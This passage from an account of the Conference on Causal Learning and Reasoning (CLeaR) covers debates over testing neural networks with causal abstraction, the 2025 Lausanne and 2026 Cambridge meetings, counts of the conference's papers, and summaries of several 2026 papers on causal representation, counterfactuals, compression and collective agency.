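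In a second experiment, which gave a different result, Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A man is in a taxi" implies "a man is in a car", but with "not" in both sentences the implication fails. An algorithm with one variable for negation and one for the relation between the two words scored 100% in the ninth layer. But the part of BERT that seemed to hold the relation could be split almost perfectly (98%) into the identities of the two words. BERT had stored the two words separately, which could not be seen from the 100% score alone.

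### Maps that fit too much

A rotation is restrictive, since the theory permits any invertible map between the network's state and the new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction the test rules out almost nothing, because for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some map gives perfect agreement between them.

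The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that different inputs never lead to the same internal state. It also assumes that, for each possible answer, every layer has a state that leads to it, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. Roughly, the map can then recover the original input from the internal state, do the algorithm's calculation, and select a state that makes the network give the desired answer. Because the map does the calculation, the network need not follow the algorithm.

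Their experiments showed that this can happen in practice. On the equality task, they replaced the rotation with a flexible neural network, and agreement became nearly perfect in all three layers. It exceeded 80% even for a network with random weights. They then tested language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model must identify the recipient. With the flexible map, agreement reached 100% for models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

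But the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and training does not always find it. The rival algorithm that stores the first object still scored about 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was not powerful enough. When they tested the language models with names the map had not been trained on, agreement was low. A map that works only for the names it was trained on has probably memorised them, so testing on new kinds of input is one defence against the objection.

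Another is to allow only simple maps. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) claim that a system follows an algorithm relative to a chosen class of maps. They note that a rotation was enough for the equality task, and that later parts of a network can easily use information stored linearly. They knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, but small recurrent networks can do so, and a method limited to rotations may miss such variables. Sutter and colleagues also accept linear maps where there is reason to think the information is linear, but they object that the test cannot supply that reason because it assumes linearity.

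In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues weakened this defence by showing in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead too. They invented a false rule of English in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". A language model does not follow this rule, but its internal state may differ between "man" and "woman" along one direction, while another direction controls the choice between "is" and "are". A coordinate that runs diagonally across both directions combines them, so copying its value from a sentence about a woman to one about a man makes "are" more likely, as if the model chose its verbs by gender.

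They found the same problem with a more plausible algorithm, in which a model adds two-digit numbers by computing whether to carry a one. Copying the supposed carry variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, to 27 + 64, which has one, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and with a suitable linear map it often did. Yet when the researchers deleted the two coordinates involved, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. It evidently did not need those coordinates to add, unless other parts of the network compensated for the loss.

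Similar concerns had led to an earlier dispute. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can work through directions that normally have no effect on the output, and Wu and colleagues replied that this does not by itself make the explanation false. The 2026 objection is harder to answer because it also applies to directions the network uses for something else.

The 2026 proof casts less doubt on the equality result than on most others, because that result used plain rotations, for which the proof needs stricter conditions. In both of the new tasks, plain rotations did clearly worse than the slightly more flexible maps. Geiger and colleagues had also run their method on networks with random weights, where it did no better than guessing unless the hidden layer was far larger than the input. The score rose as the layer grew because the method had more random structure to search through.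 Modern language models have very large layers, so a high score for one is weaker evidence than the same score for a network of 16 neurons.

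## The fourth and fifth meetings, and the conference's size and standing by 2026

### Lausanne, May 2025

The fourth meeting was in Lausanne, Switzerland, from 7 to 9 May 2025. The call for papers, posted by Magliacane (2024), in *[CFP] 4th Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning (CLeaR 2025)*, lists Negar Kiyavash and Jin Tian as general chairs and Mathias Drton and Biwei Huang as program chairs. The organisers planned an in-person meeting, with online presentations for authors who could not travel.

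Kiyavash works at EPFL, a Swiss technical university in Lausanne. Huang's papers with Schölkopf, written years before CLeaR began, are the clearest link between that year's chairs and MPI-IS.

Kiyavash was also general chair of UAI that year, and Sara Magliacane, who sent out CLeaR's call, was one of UAI's two program chairs, according to AUAI's *Organizing Committee*. Zhang had held posts at both conferences in 2022. Some of the same people were running both conferences, although CLeaR might have been expected to compete with UAI.

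### Cambridge, April 2026

The fifth meeting took place from 6 to 8 April 2026 at the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, a biomedical research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts. People could also attend online, according to MIT EECS's *CLeaR 2026*. The registration page, Schmidt Center's *5th Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning (CLeaR) 2026*, presents the meeting as one of the center's own events. Uhler was at MIT when she helped found CLeaR, so the conference had now met near the home institutions of two of its founders.

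Neither page lists the general chairs. Bijan Mazaheri and Niels Richard Hansen edited the proceedings, though PMLR spells Hansen's surname "Hanson". They were probably the program chairs, since the program chairs edited the 2023 and 2025 volumes.

The timetable was tighter than before. ServiceNow's *Causal Learning and Reasoning (CLeaR), 2026* gives a submission deadline of 15 December 2025 and a decision date of 2 March, five weeks before the meeting. In 2025, authors had more than three months between decision and conference. Five weeks is a short time to get a US visa, which makes online attendance more important.

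CLeaR does not seem to have a published standing board, and its organisers do not appear to have announced a 2027 meeting by early December 2026. The calls for 2022, 2024 and 2025 were all out by the end of August the year before. But the late deadline for 2026 suggests the calendar has shifted, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that the series is in trouble.

### How the list of topics changed

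The 2023 call kept the subjects of the first one and added "Foundational theories of causation" at the end. By 2025 that topic had moved to the top. The 2025 list also included causal representation learning, which appears in no earlier call whose full text is known, and "causality-empowered foundation models". Foundation models are large models, such as language models, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Reinforcement learning no longer had its own entry and became part of a broader one on machine learning with causal principles.

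The organisers may have added causal representation learning to the list a year earlier. Kusner's announcement for 2024 listed no topics and referred readers to the conference website. Swiss Congress, a directory of events in Switzerland, printed a different list for the Lausanne meeting, apparently the 2021 list with "causal inference in philosophy and psychology" and causal representation learning added. That could be a draft, or text left over from the 2024 call. Either way, the organisers took at least two years to list a subject on which CLeaR had published since its first meeting.

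The interest in foundation models dates back to a round table on large language models at the 2023 meeting in Tübingen. *Causality in the time of LLMs*, by Zhang, Janzing and colleagues, reports the results. Its eight authors are the five chairs of that meeting and the three founders, Schölkopf, Uhler and Kun Zhang, who were therefore still taking part in the conference's discussions after they had stopped running it.

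### Counting the papers

CLeaR published 243 papers in its first five years. The table gives the number of papers in each PMLR volume, their average length, and how many of their titles contain certain phrases.

| Meeting | Papers | Average pages | "Causal discovery" | "Counterfactual" | "Causal representation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, 2022 | 48 | 22 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Tübingen, 2023 | 39 | 23 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
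| Los Angeles, 2024 | 45 | 28 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Lausanne, 2025 | 58 | 27 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Cambridge, 2026 | 53 | 32 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The conference has grown only slightly. The 2026 volume has five more papers than the first, and the largest, in 2025, has ten more. The organisers do not seem to have published submission numbers or acceptance rates, so it is unclear whether the rise in 2025 came from more submissions or a higher acceptance rate. The papers have also become about 50% longer. The limit on the main text was still 12 pages in 2025, so most of the extra length is probably in appendices.

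Counting phrases in titles is crude. The table omits Lachapelle and colleagues' 2022 paper, which is plainly about causal representation learning, because its title uses the word "disentanglement" instead. Counting every title that contains a form of "representation" or "disentangle" gives 5, 2, 3, 1 and 3 papers in the five years, though some of these are on other subjects, such as how to represent relational models. By either count, causal representation learning accounts for between 2 and 6 percent of all papers, and naming it in the 2025 call brought no visible increase. Causal discovery appears in about one title in six.

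Language models have had a little more effect. No paper's title mentioned them in the first three years, but one did in PMLR's 2025 volume and three did in 2026. One of those three papers, co-written by Janzing, is about a team of language-model agents that look for instrumental variables, which economists and others use to estimate effects when there are hidden common causes.

Papers from MPI-IS are harder to count, because the contents pages give names without institutions. Schölkopf's papers provide a minimum of five out of the 195 published after the first meeting, with three in 2023, none in 2024, and one each in 2025 and 2026. The total from his department is probably higher. Julius von Kügelgen, for example, wrote one 2023 paper with Schölkopf and another without him. Michel Besserve, who had presented work with Schölkopf at the CRL workshop at UAI 2022, co-wrote a 2025 paper without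 him. Still, Schölkopf would have more papers at the conference if it depended on his department. Uhler and Kun Zhang have none in the last two volumes.

### Beside other conferences

CLeaR is still much smaller than UAI. ML Anthology lists 200 papers for UAI 2024, more than four times as many as CLeaR published that year, and NeurIPS accepts thousands. But UAI covers everything to do with uncertainty, so the gap in causality papers must be narrower.

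The large conferences seem to have remained more important than CLeaR for causal representation learning. NeurIPS had the largest share of the earlier works on the CRL Workshop's reading list, and the subject's workshops have since moved there too. The Causal Representation Learning workshop met at NeurIPS in New Orleans in December 2023, and the CRL Workshop was held at NeurIPS a year later. The 2024 workshop was non-archival, like the one at UAI in 2022. Nobody appears to have tallied where the field's main results have appeared since 2022, so the comparison is a matter of judgement.

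The workshops and CLeaR share papers. Andreas Sauter and two colleagues presented a method for causal discovery at the UAI workshop in 2022 and published it at CLeaR the next year. Lachapelle published at CLeaR first, then took a sequel to the same workshop. Aragam (2026), in *[CFP] Causality in the Age of AI Scaling Workshop at AISTATS 2026*, announced a workshop for much the same people, held in Morocco a month after the Cambridge meeting, on combining causal models with large-scale prediction. Bryon Aragam also had a paper on disentangled representations at CLeaR that April, written with Liam Solus, who had helped to organise the first meeting.

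### Arrows that come and go

*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* is the only 2026 paper whose title mentions causal representation learning. Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) take up the idea behind the 2022 paper on counting arrows and try to recover the fixed properties of a physical system, such as the friction of a floor, from recordings of how the system moves. Older methods need a list of candidate equations. Ordinary neural networks do not, but their internal variables usually mix the properties together.

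The new element is that causal arrows may exist only in some states. For example, a ball might roll across a floor and sometimes hit a cushion. Over the whole recording, the floor's friction and the cushion's springiness both affect the ball, so the overall graph has an arrow from each to the ball and doesn't distinguish them. But when the ball is away from the cushion, only friction affects it. A learner that detects when the arrow from springiness is missing can isolate friction.

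Baumgartner and colleagues proved a condition on the graph under which the properties can be separated, up to their order and a smooth, reversible change of scale. They also showed that state-dependent arrows never give weaker guarantees than the overall graph. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a penalty for using too many connections. The transformer recovered the properties in four simulated settings where rival methods failed. As in the 2022 experiments, none of the data were recorded from real systems.

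*A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* starts from the same difficulty, that pixels and fragments of words are poor candidates for causes, but Park and Zhou (2026) define causal effects on events rather than trying to learn better variables. If blood pressure is the variable, "blood pressure is above 140" is an event. A drug could make that event less likely without changing the probability of a dangerously low reading, and a statement about the variable as a whole would not distinguish the two. They define when an event is affected and by how much, and the usual measures of a treatment's effect are special cases of their definitions. This makes it possible to state causal questions about images without first finding hidden variables. But somebody still has to specify which arrangements of pixels count as the event "there is a cow", which was much of the original problem.

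### What would have happened

Counterfactual questions have become more common at CLeaR, from one paper title in the first year to six in the fifth. These questions are about what would have happened to a particular person if something had been different. Answering them is harder than predicting the average result of an intervention, because nobody observes the same person both with and without a treatment.

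Bodik (2026), in *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome*, makes the missing information explicit. Write Y(0) for a person's outcome without treatment, Y(1) for the outcome with it, and X for what else is known about the person. The quantity of interest is

μ(x, y) = E[Y(1) | X = x, Y(0) = y],

the expected outcome with treatment for somebody whose outcome without it was y. It depends on ρ, the correlation between the two outcomes among people with the same x, and even unlimited data cannot reveal ρ.

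Suppose that patients of a certain kind score 50 on average without a drug and 60 with it, and that both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. One untreated patient scored 70. The patient's expected score with the drug is then 60 + 20ρ. If ρ = 0, the patient's actual score is irrelevant and the answer is 60. If ρ = 1, the drug adds ten points and the answer is 80. Bodik observes that many common methods implicitly choose one of these extremes. A doctor who believes that ρ lies between 0.5 and 0.8 would get a range of 70 to 76, which is more useful than either extreme if the belief is right. The method gives prediction intervals as well as averages, but their coverage depends on assumptions about ρ that cannot be checked against the data.

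The same gap is a problem for fairness, which has been one of CLeaR's topics from the start. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's sex, race or other sensitive attribute been different. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, point out that without further assumptions no amount of data can guarantee this, and that many existing methods can produce unfair predictions even when the assumptions hold. They state assumptions that determine the counterfactuals up to a known ambiguity, then train a predictor to be fair in the worst case that the ambiguity allows. This choice is cautious, since the worst case may be far from the truth, and a stricter requirement usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

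Some of this recent work builds directly on research by people connected with Tübingen. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* reworks the 2016 method that Peters co-invented for finding causes through stable predictions. Madaleno and colleagues (2026) report that their version handles many candidate causes better and can use prior knowledge. Sergio Garrido Mejia, one of those colleagues, is also first author on Schölkopf's only paper in the 2026 volume. That paper is about predicting how several variables respond together to an intervention when the data cover them separately.

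### Causes and short descriptions

Schölkopf wrote the 2025 paper *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* with Liang Wendong and Simon Buchholz. The link between causes and compression follows from the principle of independent causal mechanisms, and the example of the weather stations in Austria and Switzerland is enough to show it.

Each station can be classed as high or low, and each day's reading as cold or warm. Suppose half of the Austrian stations and 80% of the Swiss ones are high, and in both countries high stations are cold on 90% of days and low stations on 20%. These four percentages describe both countries completely.

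Describing the same data from temperature to altitude takes six numbers, because nothing is the same in both countries. Readings are cold 55% of the time in Austria and 76% in Switzerland. The probability that a cold reading comes from a high station is 82% in Austria and 95% in Switzerland, and for a warm reading it is 11% and 33%. With k countries, the causal description needs k + 2 numbers and the other needs 3k. A program that looks for the shortest description will therefore choose the causal direction, even without any information about causes. With a single country, both descriptions need three numbers, so their length doesn't favor either direction.

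The argument would also go wrong if somebody had selected the records so that the two countries differed only in their share of cold readings, because the shortest description would then run from temperature to altitude. Compression finds whatever stays the same across datasets, which is a causal mechanism only if the datasets differ in the right way.

Another obstacle is that no algorithm can calculate the ideal measure of compression, Kolmogorov complexity, for every dataset. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the data. Practical methods have to use an upper bound, such as the length of the shortest program found so far, and a different bound may favour a different graph. Another paper in the 2026 volume takes a similar approach. Tiago Brogueira and Mário Figueiredo used minimum description length, the principle of preferring the model that gives the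 shortest description, on the old problem of telling cause from effect with only two variables.

### When several agents act as one

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), by Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond, concerns when a group of agents counts as a single agent. People often talk about companies or teams as if they had goals, and it is not obvious when this is more than a figure of speech.

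Interventions are one way to make the question precise. Two hypothetical orchards each have two workers, who each pick five crates of apples a day. In the first orchard, each worker picks five out of habit. In the second, the workers aim for ten crates in total, and each makes up for any shortfall by the other. The daily records are identical, but if the owner tells one worker to stop after three crates, the first orchard produces eight and the second still produces ten.

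A model with a single agent who aims for ten crates predicts the second result correctly but not the first. In the terms used for neural networks at the 2024 meeting, this model is a causal abstraction of the second pair of workers, at least for this intervention. The model would fail if the owner sent both workers home, since no crates would be picked whatever the pair wanted. Whether a group counts as one agent under this test therefore depends on which interventions one considers, much as the result for a network depends on which maps one allows.
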